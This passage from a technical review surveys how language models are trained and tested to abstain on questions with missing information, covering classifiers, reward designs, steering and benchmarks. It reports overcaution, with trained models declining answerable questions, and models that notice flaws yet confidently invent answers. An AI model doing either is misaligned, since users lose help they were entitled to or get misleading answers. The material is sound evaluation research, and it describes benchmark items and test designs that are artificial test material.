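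Scores also changed little. With abstentions counted as wrong, Gemini's average fell from 73.0% on the original puzzles to 66.2% after targeted deletion, the only statistically significant drop. A small drop is expected because a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

The researchers then asked each model to judge whether the original answers were still valid, showing it the original puzzle with its answers and then the damaged version. Gemini judged 33 of the 46 fragile puzzles unsolvable after targeted deletion, compared with 28 for Claude and 23 for GPT-5.4. If the judges were right that the remaining puzzles were still solvable, the score would have mislabelled 28% to 50% of the fragile puzzles, depending on the judge. But a judge that has just read the answers may find them easier to derive than a solver would, so the true share could be much lower.

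On 21 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and on seven of them it did better. Its score rose from 70% to 90% on the Cherokee puzzle after the targeted deletion, and from 31% to 54% on the Karelian puzzle after a random deletion.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each model attempted each version only once, so some scores would have risen by luck. The other 14 puzzles were ties, including the Saisiyat puzzle, where Gemini scored zero both times. Scores on a whole puzzle could also tie if the model got the damaged questions wrong in both versions.

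The perfect scores are more informative, because Gemini must have answered any damaged questions correctly too. After targeted deletion, it answered every question correctly on the Welsh, Swedish and Estonian puzzles, all of which it had judged unsolvable. Gemini has surely seen a lot of text in all three languages, so it may have known the missing words.

Majmudar and Filatova do not settle on an explanation. The models may have memorised the published answers, used their knowledge of the language or a related one, or worked out the missing forms from clues inside other words. When the researchers removed all the examples, Gemini still got 27.0% of the answers right on average, GPT-5.4 17.3% and Claude 15.1%. This suggests some prior knowledge, although a few questions may be easy to guess. The labels are wrong if the missing forms could be worked out from the remaining words, but right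 under the instructions if the models relied on memory, because they would then have broken the rule against outside knowledge.

Human experts can't easily check whether a damaged puzzle can still be solved. Someone who knows Estonian will struggle to tell whether an answer to an Estonian puzzle follows from the remaining examples or from their own knowledge of the language. It would be easier to tell with new puzzles in invented languages.

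### A checking procedure

No single check catches every surviving answer, so a tester should combine several, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Run models with the question or context missing.** Show the choices without the question, or the question without its passage, and require an answer. Accuracy well above chance means that the benchmark gives answers away or that the models remember them. Use more than one model, and shuffle the choices between runs so that a preference for one letter doesn't look like knowledge. If the abstention rule will train on the benchmark, also train a small model on the choices alone, as Chandak and colleagues did.

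2. **Run the same models on the damaged questions and compare their answers with the original key.** Invented answers should rarely match it when the answer is a name or a number. Frequent matches suggest that the answer survived. For No-Right-Answer, where the original choice is gone, look for a remaining choice that several models pick consistently.

3. **Ask independent models to find a surviving answer.** These should not be the models that made the damage or the ones taking the test. Asking for the exact words that support an answer makes their claims easy to check. For calculations, ask for two different answers that fit the remaining facts, as with the blackboard problem. Agreement between models isn't enough, since RefusalBench's human expert still rejected some questions that four models had approved.

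4. **Have people audit a random sample.** Two people should try each damaged question separately before they see the original answer, and then check whether that answer still follows. The sample should cover every type of damage and include questions that passed the automatic checks. It should also include some originals, to catch items like the one about fire.

The size of the audit limits how precisely it can estimate the share of damaged questions that can still be answered. If auditors find 22 answerable questions in a sample of 100, the true share is probably between 15% and 31%. If they find none, it could still be as high as 3%.

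The tester can then drop the faulty questions or relabel them as answerable. If the model can still answer from memory, forbidding outside knowledge in the instructions may be enough. If an audit suggests that some errors remain, the tester should report the estimated error rate beside the results, because a score of 90% on the damaged questions is much closer to the best possible score if a perfect model would get 92% than if it would get 100%.

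## Training a model or a separate rule to abstain on damaged questions

Testers who have reliable labels can use damaged questions to teach abstention as well as to measure it. They can train a separate classifier to decide when to let the model's answers through, or they can change the model itself, by training it further or by adjusting its activations as it runs. All of these methods can make a system decline questions it could have answered. They can also teach it to recognise the tester's edits instead of recognising when an answer is missing, and then it will fail on other kinds of damage.

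### A classifier beside the model

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a calibrator, a small classifier that uses a question-answering model's confidence to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. The system abstains when an error looks likely. They trained the calibrator on the model's own right and wrong answers, so in this report's terms it targeted composite risk.

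Shen and Kejriwal kept the design but changed the labels. Their classifier, Deciding when to Decide (DwD), trains on equal numbers of original questions labelled "answer" and damaged questions labelled "abstain". These labels don't depend on what the model would have said, so DwD targets decision risk. Shen and Kejriwal trained separate versions for No-Question, Wrong-Question and No-Right-Answer damage.

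DwD doesn't read the question. It receives a short list of numbers:

- the length of the question in characters
- the length of the answer the model picked
- the spread (standard deviation) of the model's confidence across the choices
- the similarity of each choice to the question
- the spread of those similarities

Shen and Kejriwal (2024) also list the confidence in each choice. To measure similarity, they use a small language model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For a question about spilled water, "a cotton towel" should score higher than "to catch an early flight".

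These numbers go into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. It might check whether the question is longer than 40 characters, then whether any choice has a similarity above 0.5. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. If 80 trees out of 100 vote "answer", the forest gives a probability of about 0.80 that the question has an answer.

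Shen and Kejriwal compared DwD with three baselines. The first decided whether to abstain by a coin toss. The second abstained when the spread of the model's confidence fell below a threshold tuned on the training questions. The third was a calibrator inspired by Kamath and colleagues, a random forest that used the question length, the answer length and the confidence in each choice. It was trained on the same damaged questions as DwD, so it differed from DwD mainly in not using the similarity between the question and the choices.

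### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar damage

The table gives the percentage of DwD's decisions that were correct when it worked with RoBERTa. The first figure in each cell is for the kind of damage used in training (the in-domain test), and the second is the average for the other two kinds (the out-of-domain test). Half the questions in each test were damaged, so random guessing would score 50%.

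| Benchmark | Trained on No-Question | Trained on Wrong-Question | Trained on No-Right-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 97 / 51 | 83 / 68 | 84 / 63 |
| aNLI | 100 / 50 | 94 / 77 | 83 / 88.5 |
| SocialIQA | 100 / 50 | 79 / 62 | 63 / 66.5 |
| HellaSwag | 100 / 50 | 94 / 75 | 82 / 90 |

The No-Question results show DwD relying on a shortcut, a surface sign of tampering that identifies damaged questions. Length is one of DwD's inputs, and checking for zero length separates the training questions perfectly, so the trees gain little from using other inputs. With the other two kinds of damage, every question has some text, so the rule answers all of them, including the damaged half, where it should abstain. The in-domain test alone would not have revealed this failure.

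The calibrator also receives the length, and it failed in the same way, scoring 95% to 100% on blank questions and 50% on the other kinds. The baseline that used only the spread of confidence couldn't rely on length. It scored 53% to 71% on blank questions, but on the other kinds it beat DwD on three of the four benchmarks, with scores of 56% to 62%.

Shen and Kejriwal report that the rules trained on the other two kinds of damage scored an average of nine percentage points lower on out-of-domain tests than on in-domain tests. Almost all of the drop came from the rules trained on Wrong-Question, which fell from an average of 87.5% to 70.5%. Those trained on No-Right-Answer fell only from 78% to 77%, and did better on unfamiliar damage than on familiar damage on three of the four benchmarks. Blank and mismatched questions are probably easier to detect, so a rule trained to spot a missing answer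 can often catch them too. This suggests that training on the subtler damage generalizes better, although the evidence comes from one model and four similar benchmarks.

DwD may still be using a weaker shortcut. On Wrong-Question and No-Right-Answer, the calibrator scored between 50% and 73% in-domain, against 63% to 94% for DwD, so DwD presumably relies mostly on the similarity scores. Those scores can reveal a mismatched question or an off-topic choice, but not whether foil absorbs water. Shen and Kejriwal acknowledge that training on artificial examples may lead the rule to detect ambiguity rather than whether a question can be answered, which matters most on undamaged questions.

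The accuracy figures also combine both kinds of decision error. With a score of 94% on HellaSwag, DwD could have declined anywhere from none to 12% of the original questions.

A classifier can instead use the model's activations, which contain far more information than a few summary numbers. Liu and colleagues trained one on 2,000 pairs of original and damaged problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) and used it to decide when to remind a reasoning model not to make assumptions. The method also helped on UMWP, a set of simpler word problems that people had labelled. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 54.7% of the unanswerable problems, up from 30.7%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones barely changed (77.7% to 77.3%).

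### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

A separate classifier can block an answer, but it can't show the user what is missing. Developers can train the model itself to do that. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair questions with the responses they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

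Reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers tends to reduce abstention. Song and colleagues, who created SUM, found that this training could cut a model's abstention rate by more than 80%. Making SUM problems 10% of the training data restored much of the lost abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

Li and colleagues found smaller effects on AbstentionBench. They measured abstention by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered F1 by 1.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 14.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

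Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on SUM. SUM's target response for a damaged problem is just an abstention, with no reasoning. A model can fit every damaged example by learning one sentence, and it may then use that sentence for every problem. Li and colleagues therefore had a larger model write out its reasoning and kept about 23,000 responses that ended in abstention. They mixed these with about 57,000 answerable problems, then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics.

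The models still became too cautious. The 14-billion-parameter model got 76.7% of answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for one trained by Li and colleagues' method. When the prompt included an invitation to abstain, the gap widened, with scores of 68.1% and 84.0%.

The SUM-trained models nevertheless had the higher F1, which shows how poorly F1 penalises excessive caution. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 47% of the AbstentionBench questions call for abstention. A model that always abstained would therefore have an F1 of about 64%, while their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% when it was not invited to abstain.

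One method trains a model to compare two written solutions and judge which is more trustworthy, before any training in mathematics. It uses no damaged questions. The training preserved accuracy, but when the model wasn't told it could abstain, it still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined.

### A reward for saying what is missing

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for explaining why it abstained. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, including explanations of what was missing. They then applied reinforcement learning on SUM problems, about 30% damaged and 70% answerable, with these rewards:

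| Problem | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" with the right explanation | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Damaged | None exists | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Correct formatting earned one more point in every case. A small separate model judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference.

We can work out what behaviour this reward favours. Let q be the chance that a problem has an answer, and p the chance that the model would find it if so. Answering earns qp on average. Abstaining with a correct explanation earns −q + (1 − q), or 1 − 2q. Abstaining therefore pays better when

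q < 1 / (2 + p).

If the model would certainly solve any sound version of the problem, it should abstain only when q is below one third. The cut-off rises to one half if the model has no chance of solving a sound version.

When a problem certainly has an answer, guessing always scores better than abstaining, because even a wrong guess scores 0 while abstaining loses a point. The reward thus targets decision risk, and it discourages the model from abstaining when a sound problem is too hard for it.

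The table compares several versions of the model on Abstain-Test, which draws mostly on the same collections of questions as the training data.

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable | Declined answerable | Right on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Before training, with five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
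| Trained with no penalty for declining answerable questions | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The fairer comparison for Abstain-R1 is the version trained without unanswerable questions, not the model that training started from. For every 100 answerable questions, Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones than that version, which could be a good trade in medicine but a poor one in a homework helper. Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 learned to abstain without sacrificing performance on answerable questions, because it did better on them than the starting model.

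Putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the increase in abstention without any training. This approach is worth trying before training a model.

The gains were much smaller on benchmarks not used in training. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 58.7 percentage points on Abstain-Test, but by only 10.1 points on Abstain-QA, from 30.0% to 40.1%. Abstention on answerable questions in Abstain-QA also rose, from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, another set of unanswerable questions, abstention rose by 9.1 points, from 82.3% to 91.4%.

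### Learning to abstain without damaged questions

A model can also learn to abstain on ordinary problems it fails to solve. Arora and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with c between 0 and 1. As with Terven and colleagues' threshold, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds c. This reward targets composite risk, so it allows a model to give up on a sound problem, unlike the Abstain-R1 reward.

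Training can collapse because a weak model seldom succeeds at first, so abstaining earns more reward than trying. As the model abstains more, it produces fewer successes to learn from. With c set to 0.4, a standard method trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to abstain on every training problem.

The model gets stuck because it succeeds too rarely for the reward to encourage success much. Let S, A and E be the probabilities of success, abstention and error, and let c be the reward for abstaining. Standard training maximises the expected reward, S + cA. Suppose S is 0.001, A is 0.98, E is 0.019 and c is 0.4. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, the pressure to raise the score for success is S × (1 − expected reward), or 0.001 × 0.607, which is about 0.0006.

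Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E).

As S, the chance of success, approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the penalty becomes severe. In the same example, the pressure towards success is about 0.6, a thousand times greater. In practice the method estimates probabilities such as S from a group of attempts at each problem, so the model still can't learn to succeed on a problem where every attempt fails. The 1.7-billion-parameter model finished training with 21% right answers and 58% abstentions.

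Arora and colleagues trained one model to respond to several levels of caution, set by a sentence in the prompt. The training included no unanswerable questions, but some of the caution carried over to them. On AbstentionBench, the model's average F1 rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat version of a similar model. The top score is only a little above the roughly 0.64 a model would earn by always abstaining, though this comparison is rough because the two scores come from studies that may average F1 differently.

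### Training on a single damaged problem

Some models may need very little training to abstain, because they already notice missing information but answer anyway. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. In the problem, the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One is frozen and has an extra instruction to answer if the question gives enough information and otherwise abstain. The other writes responses to the payphone problem without that instruction. At each token, training compares the probabilities the two copies assign to possible next tokens and updates the second copy to bring its probabilities closer to the first's, without showing it the correct response.

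Suppose that at some point the copy without the instruction gives a probability of 0.8 to continuing with an invented rate and 0.2 to abstaining, while the instructed copy gives 0.3 and 0.7. The difference, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53.

Training reduces the divergence between the two copies, averaged over the whole response. On an ordinary answerable problem, the divergence is already near zero, so the model learns almost nothing.

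Li and Gu used ten training steps with 32 responses each. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 questions from mathematics, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable.

| Training | Right to abstain on unanswerable | Right on answerable | Declined answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| None, with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 problems, some answerable | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
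| 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| The payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| The payphone problem with the missing rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

The last row is a good control because the two versions of the problem differ by only one sentence. Only the version missing that sentence increased abstention, so the gain didn't come from the wording or from extra training in general. Although the problem is about a phone bill, abstention also nearly tripled on graduate-level science questions, to 72.5%.

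Li and Gu argue that Qwen3-4B could already detect missing information and that training made it act on what it detected. Before training, when the model's written reasoning identified a flaw in an unanswerable question, it still invented an answer 42.7% of the time. After training, that fell to 4.5%. A classifier built to predict from the original model's activations whether a question was answerable worked about equally well on the trained model.

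The trained model also abstained more than the instructed copy it was imitating, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The repeated updates seem to have made it overshoot the copy and become more cautious in general. Longer training raised false abstentions on hard science questions, and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did best after four steps and then got worse. By the tenth step, it abstained less reliably than the untrained model did with the instruction.

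The payphone problem may also be close to a best case. Li and Gu trained on six other unanswerable problems, chosen by how much the two copies disagreed. Four raised abstention to between 80% and 83%, and two had almost no effect. Among these six, more disagreement meant better results, but the payphone problem worked better than all of them despite fairly low disagreement. A tester using this method should expect to try several problems. The method also requires a model that already abstains more when told it may.

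### Steering the model's activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. Researchers find a pattern in the activations that goes with the behaviour they want, then add that pattern while the model runs. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, did this for LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They began with multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with "Unanswerable" as one of the choices, and damaged them in four ways:

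| Damage | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Pair the question with a different image | "What is the man holding?" with a photograph of an empty beach |
| Ask about an object that isn't there | "What colour is the bicycle?" when the street has no bicycle |
| Add a false assumption | "Why is the sleeping dog wet?" when the dog is running |
| Remove the right choice | "What colour is the bus?" without "red" among the choices |

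To find the patterns, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it answered correctly. They left out damaged questions that the model had answered anyway, because its activations in those cases would reflect the decision to answer.

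At each chosen layer, they took the three features most closely tied to abstaining and the three most closely tied to answering. While the model read a new question, they shifted its activations:

new activations = old activations + g × α × (abstaining features − answering features).

Here α sets the overall strength of the shift. The value g, between 0 and 1, is larger when the abstaining features are already active, so the shift should have less effect on questions that look answerable.

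The next table shows the model's accuracy on UNK-VQA, which mixes several kinds of altered question, and on the three parts of the MM-UPD benchmark, before and after steering.

| Test | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 33.2% → 50.3% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 78.1% → 84.6% | 76.3% → 75.1% |
| MM-UPD, choices don't fit the question | 65.3% → 77.4% | 78.8% → 77.9% |
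| MM-UPD, right choice missing | 32.3% → 40.9% | 81.1% → 80.4% |

Accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly on MM-UPD but substantially on UNK-VQA, where the model lost about one right answer in six. Simply telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked much worse on UNK-VQA, because it then declined nearly every question and got only 6.1% of the answerable ones right.

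Steering worked least well when the right choice was missing, even though the researchers had used that kind of damage to find the features. After steering, the model handled both the answerable and the damaged version of a question correctly in 30.2% of pairs, compared with 41.3% for a simple threshold on the model's own probabilities. The other three kinds of damage create a mismatch between the question and the image, so the features with the strongest overall signal probably track mismatch. Including a kind of damage in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule will detect it.

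Hasanov and colleagues also used features found with SUM to steer Qwen3.5-2B, another model that handles both images and text, on text-only questions. On three other sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.2% on unanswerable problems and fell from 71.3% to 69.2% on answerable ones. Steering didn't help on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine facts from several passages. The features came from the point where the model finished reading the question, but on MuSiQue a missing fact may not become apparent until the model tries to connect the passages.

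### Choosing the training questions

No single share of damaged questions works best. Song and colleagues used 10%, Liang and colleagues about 30%, and Shen and Kejriwal 50%. The reward can matter as much as the training mixture. When Abstain-R1 was trained on the same mixture without a penalty for declining answerable questions, it declined 36.2% of them instead of 20.4%.

For a separate classifier, the mixture also affects how to read the output. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of original and damaged questions gives a new question a 70% chance of being unanswerable. If only 5% of the questions users ask are unanswerable, the odds need adjusting:

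(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12.

Odds of 0.12 correspond to a probability of about 11%, so the system should usually answer. Without this adjustment, it would decline to answer many good questions.

If every edited question in the training data is labeled "abstain", a rule can succeed by detecting edits. A tester should therefore also edit some questions without removing their answers and label them "answer". In No-Right-Answer, for example, the off-topic choice appears only in damaged questions. Replacing a wrong choice with an off-topic one in some of the original questions would make it useless as a clue. RefusalBench's low-intensity edits could serve the same purpose for passages. Training on several kinds of damage should also make such shortcuts less useful, but Shen and Kejriwal trained each rule on only one kind, so they didn't test this.

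At least one kind of damage should be kept out of training. With four kinds, a tester can train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. The kinds should be detectable by different signs, because a rule that has learned to detect off-topic choices may pass a test on mismatched questions without having learned anything about missing answers. All versions of a question should also be kept together in either the training data or the test data, as Li and Gu arranged, or the model may recognise the original question.

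It also helps to run two quick baselines before trusting a trained rule. One is a classifier that receives only the question's length. If it does nearly as well as the full rule, the damage is too easy to spot. The other is the untrained model, clearly instructed that it may abstain and given a few worked examples. A trained rule should beat both on the kind of damage left out of training, without declining many more answerable questions.

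## Running the test and scoring it

A model may abstain on a damaged question because it detected the damage, or just because the instructions allow it to abstain. A good test measures the two effects separately.

### Four versions of each question

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) did this with MedAbstain, a benchmark of about 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions. Half come from MedQA and half from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. To damage a question, GPT-4.1-mini listed its key facts, picked the one a solver would most need, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then ran each question with and without the removed fact, and with and without an "abstain" choice in a random position.

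The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on MedQA.

| Version | Picked the original right answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | Not possible |
| Original, with an abstain choice | 54.8% | 13.1% |
| Key fact missing | 47.7% | Not possible |
| Key fact missing, with an abstain choice | 39.9% | 21.4% |

Adding the abstain choice alone produced an abstention rate of 13.1%, and also removing the key fact raised it by only 8.3 percentage points, to 21.4%. A tester who ran only the last version might have attributed the full 21.4% to the missing facts.

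The models differed greatly in how often they abstained. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the Qwen2.5 family, abstained on 38.2% of the original questions and 48.9% of the damaged ones. The four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, never abstained on either set. This may be partly because the instructions said that one of the options was correct and that the models should make their best effort to select it.

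Medical annotators also reviewed a sample of 49 damaged questions and judged that abstaining was appropriate for 38 of them (77.55%), so a clinician could still answer the other 11 with confidence. The Qwen model under review abstained on seven of the 49, and five of those abstentions were justified, a precision of 71.43%. It should have abstained on 38, so its recall was only 13.16%.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to abstain when it should, which its low recall supports. They also conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily, but its precision doesn't support this. Because 77.55% of the questions called for abstention, abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 78%, slightly better than the model's. The model abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and 18% of those that didn't (two out of 11), so this sample gives no sign that it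 could tell them apart. With only seven abstentions, the true precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%.

### Conformal prediction

Machcha and colleagues report that the abstain choice raised the models' uncertainty far more than the missing facts did. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of choices that should include the right answer at a rate the tester picks, here 90%.

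The tester starts with calibration questions whose answers are known. Each question gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The tester then finds the threshold that 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new question, each choice is scored as 1 minus its probability, and the prediction set includes every choice that scores no higher than the threshold.

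If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every choice with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four choices probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains two of them. When it gives 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the set contains all four, which suggests that the model is less sure.

The set is guaranteed to include the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new questions resemble the calibration questions. This guarantee means little when no choice is right, because then no set can include the right answer. The procedure still produces a set, which may be small. A model asked which of a dog, a cow and a horse lays eggs might give them probabilities of 0.66, 0.20 and 0.14. The set would contain the dog and the cow, which looks like a fairly confident result.

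MedAbstain avoids this problem in theory by still counting the original answer as correct after removing the key fact. The guarantee then covers the answer to the complete question, but that answer often no longer follows from the remaining facts.

Set size is also a doubtful way to compare the effects of an abstain choice and a missing fact, because adding a choice gives the set one more possible member. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step on MedQA, its sets averaged 5.00 choices without the abstain choice and 6.00 with it, whether or not the key fact was missing. Evidently every set contained every choice, so the average rose only because the list was longer. For Qwen2.5-14B, adding the abstain choice raised the average from 2.9 to 3.4 choices, and removing the key fact raised it from 2.9 to 3.3, so the two effects were about equal.

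A model can also have large sets because it is overconfident. On AMBOSS, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 82%, but its average set grew from 2.4 choices to 5.1. The model likely gave almost all the probability to the answer it picked. To cover 90% of the right answers, the threshold then had to allow choices with almost no probability, which would include nearly every choice.

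The abstention rates are easier to interpret. They support the narrower conclusion that some models abstain often once they have the option, and that removing an essential fact raises the rate less than one might hope.

### AbstentionBench

MedAbstain tests one kind of damage in one field. AbstentionBench is much broader, with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include questions with false premises or missing details, as well as subjective questions and requests whose intent is unclear. In one question, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

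Most of the datasets already existed. The researchers made three more by taking questions from popular mathematics and science benchmarks and deleting everything before the final question. This removes more information than deleting a single fact, so these questions should be among the easier ones to recognise as unanswerable.

Performance varied widely between datasets. On one set of unknowable questions, some models abstained almost every time they should have, while on MediQ, a medical dataset, some almost never did. An average over 20 datasets is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle any one of them. The finding that size hardly matters is based partly on comparing the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

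The 24% average loss from reasoning training comes from two comparisons. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. Each reasoning model was made by further training the model it was compared with, so the extra training is the likely cause of the difference. But two pairs are a small basis for a claim about reasoning models in general.

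The researchers also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made its answers more accurate, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often detect a flaw without acting on it.

Both standard and reasoning models abstained more often when the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) described when to abstain, and they lost little precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

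The scores have two limitations. The main measure is recall, which a model could maximise by always abstaining. The researchers report that precision was generally high, but RefusalBench found that models missing fewer necessary abstentions tended to make more needless ones. The scores also depend on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which judged whether each response was an abstention. Its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so a difference of a few points between two models may not mean much.

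All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-5 did fairly well in Kim and Jung's test, but that test covered only one kind of damage, so it doesn't show whether newer models also do better on false premises or unclear requests.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the relative risk ratio

Recall and precision measure how well a rule handles questions that call for abstention. On original questions, where the aim is to catch the model's own mistakes, Shen and Kejriwal use sensitivity and specificity:

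sensitivity = P(the rule answers | the model's top choice is right)

specificity = P(the rule abstains | the model's top choice is wrong).

A rule that always answers has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. A rule that always abstains has the reverse.

They also report a single figure, the relative risk ratio, which they define as

P(the model's top choice is wrong | the rule answers) / P(the model's top choice is right | the rule abstains).

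They take a ratio significantly below 1 as evidence that the rule reduces composite risk, but a coin toss can also score well below 1. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right, and we compare a coin toss with a trained rule.

| | Coin toss | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 40 | 72 |
| Wrong answers given | 10 | 8 |
| Right answers withheld | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 10 | 12 |
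| Sensitivity | 50% | 90% |
| Specificity | 50% | 60% |
| Relative risk ratio as defined above | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| Usual relative risk | 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17 |

The trained rule is better, since it gives far more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but both get a ratio of 0.25. For a coin toss, the ratio is the model's error rate divided by its accuracy, so it is below 1 whenever the model is right more than half the time. A good rule gives fewer wrong answers, which lowers the top of the fraction. But fewer of the answers it withholds are right, which lowers the bottom and pushes the ratio back up.

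In medicine, relative risk usually compares the chance of the same outcome in two groups. Here it would be the error rate among answers the model gave, divided by the error rate among answers it withheld. A rule that decides by coin toss would score 1, and a useful rule would score lower.

This flaw affects the published results. With RoBERTa on aNLI, the best trained rule had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 58.0%, compared with 50.5% and 48.7% for the coin toss. But their ratios were nearly equal, at 0.237 for the trained rule and 0.241 for the coin toss, which wrongly suggests that training achieved almost nothing.

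The ratio can also make a useless rule look good. Shen and Kejriwal trained rules on RoBERTa's confidence scores and then applied them to GPT-3.5-Turbo. On PIQA, one rule scored 0.227, lower than its 0.308 with RoBERTa, which they cite as a sign that the rule generalises. But with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rule let through 82.6% of the right answers and 79.4% of the wrong ones.

A quick way to check a rule is to add its sensitivity and specificity. The sum is 1 if the rule's decisions are unrelated to whether the model is right. For the rules trained on mismatched questions, the sums across the four benchmarks ranged from 1.31 to 1.64 with RoBERTa, but only from 0.99 to 1.03 with GPT-3.5. These rules were therefore almost no help in predicting which answers GPT-3.5 would get wrong, so a tester should retrain or at least recheck a rule before using it with another model.

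### How sure a model should be before it answers

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether a rule is cautious enough, because that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The scoring scheme that Terven and colleagues used can be restated in terms of that harm. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining scores 0, a model whose chance of being right is p earns an average of p − (1 − p)k by answering. It should therefore answer if

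p > k / (1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 99 | 99% |

On a test with damaged questions, p has to account for the chance that there is no right answer. A model might assign its answer a 90% chance of being right if the question is sound, but also assign a 20% chance that the question is damaged. Its overall chance of being right is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. It should answer if k is 2, where the threshold is 67%, but not if k is 3.

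The formula also assumes that abstaining carries no penalty. If the model loses c points for abstaining, perhaps because a person then has to deal with the question, the threshold falls to (k − c) / (1 + k). With k = 4 and c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 60% sure.

### Whether models respond to the stakes

A tester can state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) did this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering. The models abstained on only 6% to 42% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

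The researchers then asked the models whether to take an equivalent gamble with the science removed, and the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently work out that the bet was bad, but didn't apply this reasoning while also trying to answer a question.

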